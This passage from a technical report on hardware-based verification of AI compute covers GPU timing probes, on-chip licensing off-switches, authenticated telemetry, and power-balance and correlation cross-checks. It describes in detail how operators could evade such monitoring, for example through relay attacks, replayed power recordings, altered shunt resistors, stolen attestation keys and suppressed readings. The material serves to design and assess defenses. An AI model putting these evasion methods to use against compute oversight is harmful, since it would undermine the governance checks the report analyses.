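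Such enclosures are difficult to build in data centers. A current AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave through the enclosure, and every air hole or coolant pipe is a possible way in. Hardware also fails often. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Technicians would have to open a sealed enclosure to make repairs, unless it contained spare GPUs.

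Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device. The cost matters because an operator would have to open thousands of enclosures to hide a large training run, whereas someone stealing a model might need to open only one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the whole FlexHEG design as plausible but says it has no working prototype. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power at high resolution and is not an interlock. A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes a system that could be added to existing AI hardware and, in principle, assembled from off-the-shelf parts. Physical security is a prerequisite for that system.

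### Timing the GPU on test problems

A verifier who can't enclose the GPU could instead give it problems to solve and measure how long the answers take. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues, develops four such probes for when neither the host computer nor the GPU's firmware is trustworthy. The GPU can't produce a correct answer without doing the work, and if it is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

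| Probe | Task | What it occupies | Answer times | Difficulty of outsourcing, as rated by its designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | Highly variable | High |
| Sequential delay function | Square a number over and over | General-purpose cores | Very regular | Medium |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large random matrices until a hash of the result is below a target | Tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models | Highly variable | Medium |
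| Memory residency | Hash random data stored in the GPU's memory | Memory | Late if the data has moved elsewhere | High |

Except in the memory test, an answer is much easier to check than to find. For a hash puzzle, the verifier computes a single hash. In the sequential delay function, the GPU calculates

y = g^(2^T) mod N

by squaring T times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't speed up a single chain. Monfared and colleagues ran up to 256 chains at once to occupy more of the GPU, and a short proof lets the verifier check each result without repeating the squarings.

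To check a claimed matrix product C = A × B, the verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, which is far less work than computing the product. A wrong product passes one round with a probability of at most one half, so it passes five rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 32. GPUs round their results, so the verifier also has to allow for small differences.

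### From challenge to decision

Suppose a verifier wants to check that a GPU is free and sets a hash puzzle that a free GPU solves every 2 seconds on average.

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a salt, and starts a clock.
2. The GPU combines the salt with one input after another until it finds a hash below the target, then returns that input.
3. The verifier checks the hash, records the time and sends a new salt. The GPU can't work ahead, because it doesn't know the next salt.
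4. After 20 answers, the verifier adds up the times and compares the total with a limit.

A single answer reveals little, because finding one is a matter of luck. Even a free GPU takes more than 6 seconds about 5% of the time. The limit for the total is

limit = χ²(2n, 1 − α) / (2λ) + n × t₀

where n is the number of answers, λ is the lowest acceptable solving rate, α is the share of GPUs solving at exactly that rate that the verifier is willing to fail by mistake, and t₀ is the network delay per answer. The χ² value comes from a standard statistical table. With 20 answers, a rate of 0.5 per second, an α of 5% and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the limit is 55.8 + 1, or 56.8 seconds. A free GPU takes 41 seconds on average and passes 95% of the time. A GPU that spends half its capacity on hidden work takes 81 seconds on average and passes only about 7% of the time.

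Monfared and colleagues also give a simpler rule, under which the verifier accepts the GPU if its average time is at most 1/λ, which is 2 seconds here. A GPU working at exactly the required rate would fail that test 47% of the time, so the verifier would have to set the required rate well below the rate a free GPU can reach.

The memory test needs only one response from the GPU. The verifier first fills most of the GPU's memory with random data, which can't be compressed. Later, at an unpredictable moment, it sends a new random number, and the GPU has to compute a hash that reads the stored data in an unpredictable order. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe. This adds a delay of roughly the amount of data fetched divided by the speed of the link, so fetching 20 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes a second would add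 about 0.4 seconds.

### What the timing experiments found

The memory test had the clearest result. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of test data, moving the data out of the GPU's memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell whether the data had been moved. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-72B, a language model too large for the remaining memory, it pushed out part of the test data and the answers were visibly late.

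Researchers tested the hash puzzle and the delay function on a T4, a much smaller GPU than the H100 they used for matrix multiplication. In each case, running a language model at the same time slowed the answers. Larger models generally caused longer delays, and a probe was most sensitive to work that used the same part of the chip. A verifier looking for AI training would therefore learn most from the matrix test, because training relies heavily on tensor cores, which the matrix test also uses.

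The overhead also depends on the probe. During ten-minute runs alongside language models, the three continuous probes increased power draw and memory use and noticeably slowed the models. The memory test used almost no extra power because it ran only at random moments, about once a minute on average. However, it occupied 60 gigabytes on a chip that typically has 80. That is acceptable for a GPU that is supposed to be idle, but it would interfere with most declared work on large models.

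Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators, "not designed to deliver cryptographic proof of correct execution". They did not set formal thresholds or measure how often the tests would flag a compliant operator or miss a violation. A late answer also doesn't show what the GPU was doing, because a weather simulation could delay it as much as training could.

An ordinary BMC would struggle to run some of these tests itself. A 400-kilobit-per-second sideband link would take two weeks to carry 60 gigabytes of test data, and the BMC would need its own copy of the data to check the answers. The matrices in the H100 experiment had 32,768 rows and columns, so sending one product, with over a billion entries, would take about 12 hours even at two bytes per entry. The hash puzzle is small enough for the link, but for the other tests a verifier would probably use a separate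 computer on the data network.

### Letting another GPU answer

An operator could try to pass the problems to other hardware. Monfared and colleagues chose tasks that should be slow on ordinary processors and specialized chips, and added a way to detect a different GPU model. Rounding errors in long calculations differ between GPU models, so the GPU runs a fixed series of calculations, turns the accumulated errors into a short fingerprint and uses it to scramble the test data. A different model would produce a different fingerprint and give the wrong answer.

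The fingerprint identifies the GPU model but not the individual chip. Monfared and colleagues accept outsourcing to an identical GPU under their threat model, but for a governance verifier this is a relay attack. A spare H100 could respond to every query from the verifier while the registered H100 trains an AI model. Timing wouldn't expose the relay, because passing a message to another GPU in the same building takes far less than a millisecond.

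Relaying still ties up hardware. Suppose the verifier gives each of 10,000 registered GPUs a different 60 gigabytes of data and tests them all at once. The operator then needs 10,000 GPUs with free memory somewhere. The test can therefore show how much GPU capacity is free, but not which GPUs are free. An operator with another 10,000 hidden GPUs could still pass while training on half of its GPUs, so the verifier would have to find the hidden ones by other means.

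A signature from the registered GPU would help only if its firmware did not sign answers computed elsewhere. The verifier would then rely on the GPU's firmware again, which the timing tests were designed to avoid.

### Moving the check onto the chip

A check inside the GPU itself leaves no link on the board for an operator to falsify. The most distributed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, who would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the GPU needs, such as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right. The block performs that operation only if it has recent permission:

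1. When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out of the chip, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorizes use.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it is valid, increases the allowance.
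5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working, and the GPU's calculations go wrong.

The path between the chip and the authorizer doesn't have to be trusted. A BMC could carry the random numbers and licenses over an ordinary sideband link, and an operator who altered them would only lock the GPU. Replaying an old license fails because the block has since generated a new number. With a controller on the board, by contrast, interfering with the messages can hide forbidden work.

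Having many blocks makes physical attacks harder. To free one GPU, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the operations they perform, and then repeat this for each additional GPU. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the 40,000 figure tight once designers add protection against attacks such as voltage glitches, which disturb a chip's power supply to make it skip a check. But even blocks ten times larger would take up about 5% of the chip.

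The design limits GPU use but provides little information about it. The blocks count operations but don't report whether the GPU used them for training, inference or something else. In the main version, the blocks also contain no secret, so there is nothing to steal, but they can't identify the chip. An operator could submit the random numbers from an unregistered GPU as if they came from a registered one. The authorizer would still limit how many GPUs could run, but wouldn't know which ones were running. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licenses for particular workloads or keep a signed record of the chip's activity.

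Control on the chip can also be more gradual than an off-switch. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) simulates ways to restrict memory resources inside an A100. Slowing access to the L2 cache, a store of recently used data, cut performance by up to 80% when the GPU was generating text but had little effect when it was reading a prompt. Shrinking the cache slowed prompt reading but had little effect on text generation. Performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a millisecond. The paper requires the throttling signal to come from a trusted source but leaves open how to decide when to throttle. If a controller made that decision using false telemetry, even a perfectly secure throttle would act on the wrong information.

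These circuits require a new chip design and the chipmaker's cooperation. They can't be added to chips that have already been made, and those chips would keep working without them until operators replaced them. A firmware update could bring a weaker form of licensing to some existing GPUs. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors, and Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers could reprogram existing components like these to require regular authorization. But the license check would then depend on the firmware's protection. On a chip without defenses against voltage glitches, one well-timed glitch during startup could let the operator install firmware that skips the check.

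## Whether an authenticated reading must be a true one

Today's GPUs have no built-in licensing circuits, so a verifier monitoring them would still depend mostly on readings. Researchers disagree about how reliable authentication would make those readings. Rahman and Tajdari argue that once the counters, the channel and the monitoring software are secure, an evader can only disguise the computation itself, which takes time and energy. Gargiulo and Kulp also want authenticated telemetry, but in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* they conclude that a verifier can't trust telemetry alone if the operator controls both the hardware and the software.

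Much depends on what the verifier takes a reading to prove. Suppose a controller receives a reading of 150 W from GPU 7 in an SPDM session. The verifier might draw any of four conclusions:

1. The holder of GPU 7's key protected this number.
2. The GPU in slot 7 produced it.
3. That GPU is drawing 150 W.
4. That GPU is not training a model.

| Claim | Support from SPDM | What could still make it false |
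|---|---|---|
| This key protected the number | Full, if the number travels in a session or a signed measurement | A flaw in the GPU's SPDM software |
| This GPU produced it | Partial: the certificate identifies a GPU but not its location | Relay, or a stolen key |
| The number matches the physical quantity | Indirect: attestation identifies the firmware that reported it | An altered or inaccurate sensor, or a flaw in approved firmware |
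| The quantity shows what work the GPU did | None | Different work that produces the same reading |

The stated scope of DMTF's *SPDM Specification* is the authentication of hardware identities and firmware measurements. The specification leaves the meaning of a session's contents, which it calls "application data", to other standards, so it doesn't define what a power reading sent in a session means. SPDM's signed measurements don't normally include physical quantities. For example, NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, which covers one of the company's network cards, lists a firmware version number and hashes of the firmware and its configuration.

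Attestation helps with accuracy. If the verifier trusts the manufacturer's firmware to report what the sensors measure, a matching hash rules out modified firmware that invents readings. The verifier still has to determine whether the firmware received a true measurement.

### Sensing outside the chip that holds the key

NVIDIA's public documentation doesn't make clear where its data-center GPUs measure power. According to *Device Queries*, part of NVIDIA's NVML reference, the power reading covers the GPU and associated circuitry such as memory, and on most recent models it is an average over one second. The entry doesn't give the sensor's location.

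The best public evidence comes from researchers who looked at the boards. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several NVIDIA GPUs apart and studied photographs of others. On most models since the Kepler generation of 2012, they found shunt resistors and current-monitor chips on the circuit board. A shunt is a resistor with a very low, known resistance, through which the supply current flows. The voltage across it is

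V = I × R

where I is the current and R the resistance. On the board they photographed, R is 5 milliohms, so a current of 10 amps produces 50 millivolts. The current passes through the shunts first, then the voltage regulators, and only then reaches the GPU chip.

That board was an RTX 2060 Super, a consumer model. Data-center boards probably work similarly, but a verifier would need the manufacturer to confirm this for each model.

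With this layout, the measurement starts outside the chip that holds the key, so a GPU drawing 700 W could authenticate a reading of 350 W if someone had altered a shunt. Yang and colleagues note that extreme overclockers already alter the shunts on their own cards to get past the power limit.

One remedy is to measure power inside the GPU package. Singhania, Aga and Ibrahim (2024), in *Methodology for Fine-Grain GPU Power Visibility and Insights*, used a logger on AMD's MI300X that records power every millisecond and can break the total down by component, such as compute chips and memory. By comparison, *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external power meter, reports that NVIDIA's built-in sensor updates about 10 times a second. However, the AMD logger was available only within the company, and a log kept on the GPU could still depend on sensors elsewhere on the board.

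A GPU can also estimate its power without measuring current. Yang and colleagues cite an NVIDIA patent in which older and cheaper models calculate power from activity signals inside the chip. Altering a resistor wouldn't affect this estimate, but it would be only as accurate as the formula in the firmware.

For existing boards, the verifier could seal the sensing circuit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests embedding components in materials that are difficult to work with, and pairing components so that they will not operate with unfamiliar parts. A resistor has no identity to check, so it can't be paired this way and would need the physical seal. An inspector would also have to test the circuit before sealing it, or the seal might protect an alteration the operator had already made.

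The remaining option is a second meter that the verifier owns, such as an external sensor on the supply cable. The operator would then have to make two separate instruments agree. But a difference between them doesn't prove tampering, because the GPU's own reading can be wrong without any interference. Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 GPUs and found errors of about 5%, or 35 W at 700 W, although NVIDIA's documentation gave 5 W. The A100 and H100 also measured power during only 25% of the running time, so readings for the same short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 W. These sampling errors should mostly average out over a long job, unless the work repeats in time with the sampling.

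### A genuine GPU that answers for another

An idle registered GPU can answer the verifier while an unregistered one trains a model, misleading the verifier even when every reading is accurate. Researchers in trusted computing call this kind of relay a cuckoo attack. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a two-stage defense. "Existence checking" establishes that a genuine device is answering, and "residence checking" establishes that the device is inside the machine in question. SPDM does only existence checking. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies the same gap in NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which doesn't establish where the machine physically is.

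Timing can limit how far away the answering device is. If a signed reply arrives t seconds after the challenge, the device is at most

d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 1 millisecond therefore comes from at most 150 km away. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a way to check a chip's location: a server at a known place sends a unique message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The method could show that a GPU hasn't left the country, provided that its key hasn't left the GPU.

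Within one building, a signed reply is no better than the timed test problems at exposing a relay, because the extra cable adds little delay. An extra 100 meters adds about 1 microsecond to the round trip, while sending one byte over a 400-kilobit-per-second sideband link takes about 22 microseconds.

Fixing in advance which key belongs to which machine, as *SGXIO* (2017) does for security chips, stops an attacker from substituting another chip, but it doesn't stop this kind of relay, because the registered GPU has the expected key.

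Physical attachment makes relay harder. *simTPM* (2019) notes that manufacturers have traditionally soldered security chips to the motherboard, so that only a sophisticated hardware attack could separate the two, and that a removable chip loses this protection. By the same reasoning, a GPU on a plug-in card is easier to move than one fixed to a shared baseboard. But even a permanently attached GPU could respond to the controller while another GPU did the work.

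The most direct defense against relaying is to tie the session to the device that does the work. *PRA-TLS* (2026) does this for protected programs on ordinary computers. One program receives the verifier's random number and encrypts it with a key that only its own machine can derive. The program that runs the application must then decrypt it. If an attacker relays the challenge to another machine, the two programs derive different keys and the decryption fails.

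A GPU could use one secret in the chip both to authenticate telemetry and to decrypt the job's data. An idle GPU could then no longer supply the authenticated telemetry for a job run on another GPU, because the other GPU couldn't decrypt the data. Petrie and Aarne's encrypted network cards apply a similar idea to whole clusters. But this covers only jobs that the operator runs through the system, so it wouldn't detect a secret model trained entirely on unregistered GPUs.

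### Stolen keys and compromised firmware

All of these defenses assume that the GPU's secret has not leaked. Physical attacks published since 2025 have extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines (The Hacker News, 2025), so a verifier can't assume that a key stays secret while the operator holds the hardware.

In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protections. SecurityWeek reported that AMD takes the same position, and according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, AMD plans no firmware updates in response. This exclusion may suit a cloud customer who trusts the provider's physical security, but in the governance case, the operator who controls that security is also the party being monitored.

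A verifier who learns that a key is compromised can revoke it, or refuse to accept it from then on. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's GPU security, the key that signs a GPU's attestation reports depends on both a permanent secret and the firmware, much as in the DICE standard. If the firmware has a flaw, the verifier can reject keys from that version, and the GPU gets a new one when the operator installs the repaired firmware. If the permanent secret leaks, an update doesn't help, because whoever has the secret can derive the new key too, so the verifier would have to stop accepting that GPU altogether.

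Revocation also requires the verifier to notice the theft. A message made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. The verifier might see the same key in two places at once or find a GPU that someone has opened, but a careful operator would avoid leaving either sign. Even after discovering a theft, the verifier might not know how many months of earlier readings to discard.

The damage from one stolen key depends on whether other GPUs share it. DMTF strongly recommends a unique identity key for each device but leaves key generation outside the standard's scope. A governance scheme would need to require unique keys, or a key taken from one opened GPU could compromise thousands of others.

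Tamper-protected enclosures are meant to prevent the theft. O'Gara and colleagues describe one design in which the key comes from the enclosure itself. Tiny manufacturing differences give each enclosure unique electrical properties, which a circuit converts into a key at startup. Opening the enclosure changes those properties, so the circuit can no longer produce the key. This protection works without a battery when the power is off, unlike a tamper sensor that has to erase a stored key. But most research on such protection concerns small, low-power devices, and adapting it to AI chips that draw hundreds of watts could take substantial work.

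O'Gara and colleagues also note that operators replace AI chips every few years. If each generation fixes the flaws of the last, an attack that takes years to develop will be useful for only a limited time. This somewhat reduces the risk to a long-term agreement, but a large training run takes only months, so even a short-lived attack could last through one.

### What 100% utilization means

Even an accurate reading may say little about the work. As a formula, the definition of utilization in NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* is

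U = 100 × (time with at least one kernel running) / (length of the sample period)

A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and the formula doesn't include how much of the GPU it uses. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports that a job on just one of an A100's 108 processing units could still produce a reading of 100%.

*Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026), a field report on training with a recent NVIDIA GPU, contains an even clearer example:

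| What the GPUs were doing | Utilization | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices | 100% | About 940–1,040 W |
| Exchanging data | 100% | About 640 W |
| Stuck in a deadlock | 100% on all but one GPU, 0% on that one | About 190–195 W |
| Idle | 0% | About 135 W |

In the deadlock, the GPUs were waiting for a data exchange that never finished. The waiting was itself a running kernel, so the reading stayed at 100% although training had stopped. An authenticated reading of 100% would be accurate both for a GPU training at full speed and for one doing no useful work.

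More detailed counters can separate these cases. NVIDIA's monitoring software can report how active the processing units are, and according to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), NVML itself has offered more detailed measurements since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) lists further measures, such as how busy each type of arithmetic unit is and how much memory bandwidth is in use.

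For governance, the counters would also have to resist tampering. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset ordinary performance counters. They propose "secure meters", which users can't reset, to count arithmetic operations, data transfers and tensor-core use. Even these would not identify training by themselves, because inference also consists largely of matrix multiplication on tensor cores.

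Power separates the states in the table well, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of work either. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with different numbers in the matrices, and power varied by up to 67%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews that experiment and adds that the run with random values drew more power but did the work about 4% more slowly than the run with fixed values. The difference between useful workloads should be smaller, because a developer can't fill a real model with identical numbers.

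The best reply is to look at how several readings change over time instead of relying on one level. Rahman and Tajdari's two-stage classifier leaves out average levels in its second stage, partly because an evader can imitate them, and relies more on patterns such as regular repetition. Its 98.2% accuracy shows that authentic readings can be strong evidence of training when the verifier interprets them together. But the conclusion that a GPU isn't training is then a statistical judgment, and signing each reading doesn't make it more certain.

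### When readings stop

An operator who can't falsify a reading might block it. The controller would detect the missing reading, but couldn't determine from that alone whether someone had blocked it. GPUs also become unreachable without tampering, and NVML has an error code for one that has "fallen off the bus" or is inaccessible for some other reason.

The strictest rule is to shut down any GPU that stops reporting. The operator would then gain nothing by blocking readings, but ordinary faults would also cause shutdowns. If each GPU accidentally lost contact once every five years, a cluster of 10,000 would have more than five shutdowns a day, and each could interrupt a training run that uses the whole cluster. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about tamper-protected enclosures, where a false-alarm rate that is negligible for one chip can disrupt a cluster of thousands.

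A shutdown command also needs a way to reach the GPU. A BMC can normally send a reset command or a power cap, but it sends them over the same sideband link that has gone silent. The controller would need a separate way to cut the power, or the GPU would have to stop by itself when its permission expired, as in Petrie's off-switch design.

Tolerating some silence avoids most of the disruption but gives the operator an allowance to exploit. If each of 10,000 GPUs may be silent 1% of the time, 2,400 GPU-hours a day could go unmonitored, equivalent to 100 GPUs running around the clock. The verifier could reduce the risk by investigating GPUs that repeatedly use their full allowance, or groups that go silent together. A failed switch can also silence a group, so the verifier would need to investigate before penalizing the operator.

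A counter that survives the outage would make it much safer to tolerate one. O'Gara and colleagues propose counters that can only increase and keep their value when the power is off. One version would save its value at regular intervals, such as every hour, and use a capacitor to save it again if the power failed. When contact returned, the GPU would report how many operations it had performed during the outage. The operator could delay this report but not erase the work from it. A GPU capable of 10^15 operations a second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, so an increase of 3 × 10^18 during an hour's silence would mean it had been working almost continuously.

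The counter would not help if the GPU never reported again. An operator could claim that the GPU had failed and secretly keep using it. The verifier would therefore need to inspect the GPU, read its counter if possible, and see it destroyed before removing it from the register.

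## How much falsification cross-checks would catch

An operator can easily keep up a false reading when the verifier has nothing to compare it with. Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring the device, the cluster and the facility makes deception harder with each layer, because the operator has to deceive all the monitors at once. That holds only if the layers are independent, meaning that one act of tampering can't change two of them together. Temperature and clock speed aren't independent checks on power, because all three are reported together and an operator with a good model of the GPU can fabricate them all. Measuring the electricity that enters the server would be a better check, since the verifier could meter the supply cables.

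### The power balance

Everything a server draws goes either to its GPUs or to something else inside it. A verifier can therefore calculate

D = M − G − O

where M is the metered power entering the server, G is the sum of the GPUs' reported power, and O is an estimate of the other load, such as processors, memory, fans and losses in the power supplies. D should be close to zero. If it is large and positive, something is drawing power that nobody has reported.

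The following numbers are assumed, to show the scale. Eight GPUs draw 700 W each and the other parts draw 1,000 W, so the meter should show 6,600 W. The meter has a standard error of 2%, or 132 W, and the estimate of the other load has one of 150 W. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard error of D is

√(132² + 150²) ≈ 200 W

A verifier's alarm set at three standard errors will trigger at 600 W. If errors are normally distributed, a server with unfalsified telemetry would trigger it in about 1 of every 740 checks.

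| False report | D | Chance of an alarm per check |
|---|---|---|
| One busy GPU reported at 100 W | 600 W | 50% |
| Two busy GPUs reported at 100 W | 1,200 W | 99.9% |
| All eight reported at 100 W | 4,800 W | Practically certain |
| All eight reported 75 W too low | 600 W | 50% |

The balance easily detects an operator who reports a server full of busy GPUs as idle, but a single GPU falsely reported as idle is a borderline case. Underreporting every GPU by 75 W often goes undetected, but a GPU reported at 625 W still looks busy. The balance also helps detect suppression, because a GPU missing from the controller's inventory adds its full 700 W to D.

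Cross-checking GPU telemetry against a power meter works much less well when many GPUs share the meter. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes GB200 racks in which 36 GPUs share the rack's power supplies. Each rack draws an estimated 56 kW, so a 2% error is 1.1 kW, more than the 960 W budgeted for a GPU. With a single 2% meter on a 100 MW site, three standard errors come to 6 MW, enough to hide 10,000 busy GPUs at 600 W each. Using many small meters reduces the total error because their random errors partly cancel, but meters of the same model may all be wrong in the same direction.

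### Random error and constant bias

Taking more readings helps with only part of the error. If b is a constant bias and s is the random error of one reading, the typical error after averaging n independent readings is

√(b² + s²/n)

Averaging 100 readings would reduce the 200 W error to 20 W only if all of it were random. A meter that reads 2% low once will probably read 2% low every time, and averaging does not remove those 132 W. Yang and colleagues saw this in the power sensor of an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. Repeating a workload narrowed the spread of the results to about 0.5%, but their average settled about 5% below the true value.

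Calibration can remove a constant bias. For each GPU they could test physically, Yang and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between its reading and an external meter's, so a few measurements at different loads would be enough to correct it. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, found a similar relationship between GPU readings and power at the wall for two other NVIDIA models. But calibration works only if the operator isn't falsifying the readings while it is done. If the operator is already under-reporting, the correction will incorporate the false readings, much as training can contaminate Kimpson's reference recordings.

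The other load is harder to estimate than the meter error. For tests on a node with four H100s, *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a laboratory meter accurate to 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. In the worked example, such a meter would be off by about 10 W, but the alarm threshold would still be about 450 W because the 150 W of uncertainty about the other load would remain.

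The 150 W figure may be optimistic. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes H100 nodes whose two main processors together draw about 128 W when idle and up to 720 W under stress. That difference of nearly 600 W is about the size of the gap left by reporting one busy GPU as idle. An operator could therefore hide a busy GPU by leaving the processors idle and claiming that they drew its power. To prevent this, the verifier also needs a trustworthy reading of the processors' power.

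Fans, memory and network equipment add to the problem. On one cluster running mixed workloads, *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) attributes about 27% of node power to parts that do no computing, including 6% to fans. The other load also changes with the workload. On Rahman and Tajdari's desktop machine, the gap between wall power and NVML's figure was 68 to 80 W for ordinary machine-learning and scientific workloads but 180 to 230 W for some disguised training, which kept the main processor busy. A verifier who knew what the machine was supposed to be running could use that extra power as a clue, but without that knowledge they would have to widen the allowance for O.

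### How accurate the GPU's own readings are

The worked example treats unfalsified GPU readings as exact. Suppose instead that each has a standard error of 5%, or 35 W, in line with the errors Yang and colleagues usually found. If the eight errors are independent, their combined standard error is about 99 W (35 × √8), and the alarm threshold rises from 600 to about 670 W. If all eight sensors err by 35 W in the same direction, D shifts by 280 W.

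A sensor's location can matter as much as how well it works. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) compared two power measurements on Frontier, a supercomputer with AMD MI250X GPUs. Power calculated from energy counters inside the GPU package was consistently about 9% lower than readings from sensors on the node's motherboard, mainly because the circuits that step down the voltage lose some power. On 5,600 W, a 9% loss is 504 W, nearly enough to trigger the alarm with nobody cheating. Similarly, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module, used 1.125 times as much energy as the reading for the GPU and its memory showed.

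The verifier also has to choose among several power readings. On an H100, the "instant" reading is affected by gaps in sampling, while the default reading blurs short events. Yang and colleagues reduced the sampling errors in their own tests by inserting short delays between repetitions, but a verifier can't insert delays into an operator's training run.

The cumulative energy counter is usually the better choice for a power balance, because dividing the increase in energy by the elapsed time gives the average power without having to catch every fluctuation. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on this counter because one-second averages blur short events. The counter still needs time to give a stable measurement, which took windows of five seconds in *Kareus* (2026), a study of energy use in training. The counter's accuracy is also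 uncertain, because Kimpson and colleagues found no published specification for the A100's counter and borrowed a 5% tolerance that NVIDIA gives for the power readings of much older GPUs.

### What a balanced total misses

The balance checks only a sum, so it does not detect changes that leave the sum the same. If one GPU is training at 700 W and its neighbor is idle at 100 W, the operator can swap their readings and D stays at zero. A separate meter on each GPU would detect the swap, but no power meter would detect two GPUs exchanging serial numbers while drawing the same power.

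False utilization doesn't affect the balance either, since D contains only watts. A verifier could look for utilization that doesn't fit the power draw, but honest readings often don't fit, so treating every mismatch as tampering would mean accusing honest operators. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, an AMD MI210 reported 100% utilization at low power. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), an NVIDIA L40S running a stand-in for cryptocurrency mining reported 0% utilization while drawing 87 W, twice its idle power.

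Replay is the more serious gap because the energy balance still holds over any long period if the recording of permitted work has the same average power as the hidden work.

### Comparing the timing of fluctuations

A recording may have the right average, but its ups and downs come at the wrong moments. Let x be the metered power minus the reported power of the other GPUs and the estimated other load, and let y be the reported power of the GPU in question. Their correlation is

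r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Adding 500 W to every value of x leaves r unchanged, and so does a sensor that always reads 5% high. The constant biases that limit the power balance therefore don't matter here.

Suppose the standard deviation is 50 W for the GPU's power and 100 W for unexplained fluctuations in the rest of the server (assumed figures again). The correlation r should then be about 0.45 for genuine readings and near zero for a replay unrelated to the current work. The standard error of r for such a replay is about 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 independent readings, so the two cases are 4.5 standard errors apart. Consecutive readings resemble each other, so collecting the equivalent of 100 independent ones takes longer than 100 seconds, but probably minutes or hours rather than weeks.

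The two records have to line up in time, but OpenBMC's power entry has no timestamp. When everyone cooperates, ordinary equipment can align records reasonably well. Rahman and Tajdari matched readings from a household smart plug with NVML's to within a median of 78 milliseconds. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, measured a cluster of H100s with four power meters that had no access to network time. They used the frequency of mains electricity, which varies slightly but identically on every cable, to find that two of the meters' clocks were about 2 seconds behind. A verifier could use this method to align several meters of its own without the operator's clock.

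Smoothing inside the GPU also limits cross-checks. McDaniel and colleagues switched MI250X GPUs between idle and full load every second. The reported average power takes a few seconds to settle, so it never caught up. Power calculated from the energy counter followed the changes closely. Even one-second readings should show slower events, such as a job starting or stopping.

If the workload is too steady to provide useful fluctuations, the verifier could create some by lowering the GPUs' power cap at random moments. On Richart and colleagues' cluster, lowering the cap from 700 to 500 W reduced power by about 194 W per GPU during a standard benchmark and reduced performance by only 2.4%. An unedited recording wouldn't show the drop in power. However, if the command passes through a BMC that the operator controls, falsified software on the BMC would detect the command and could edit the recording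 to match.

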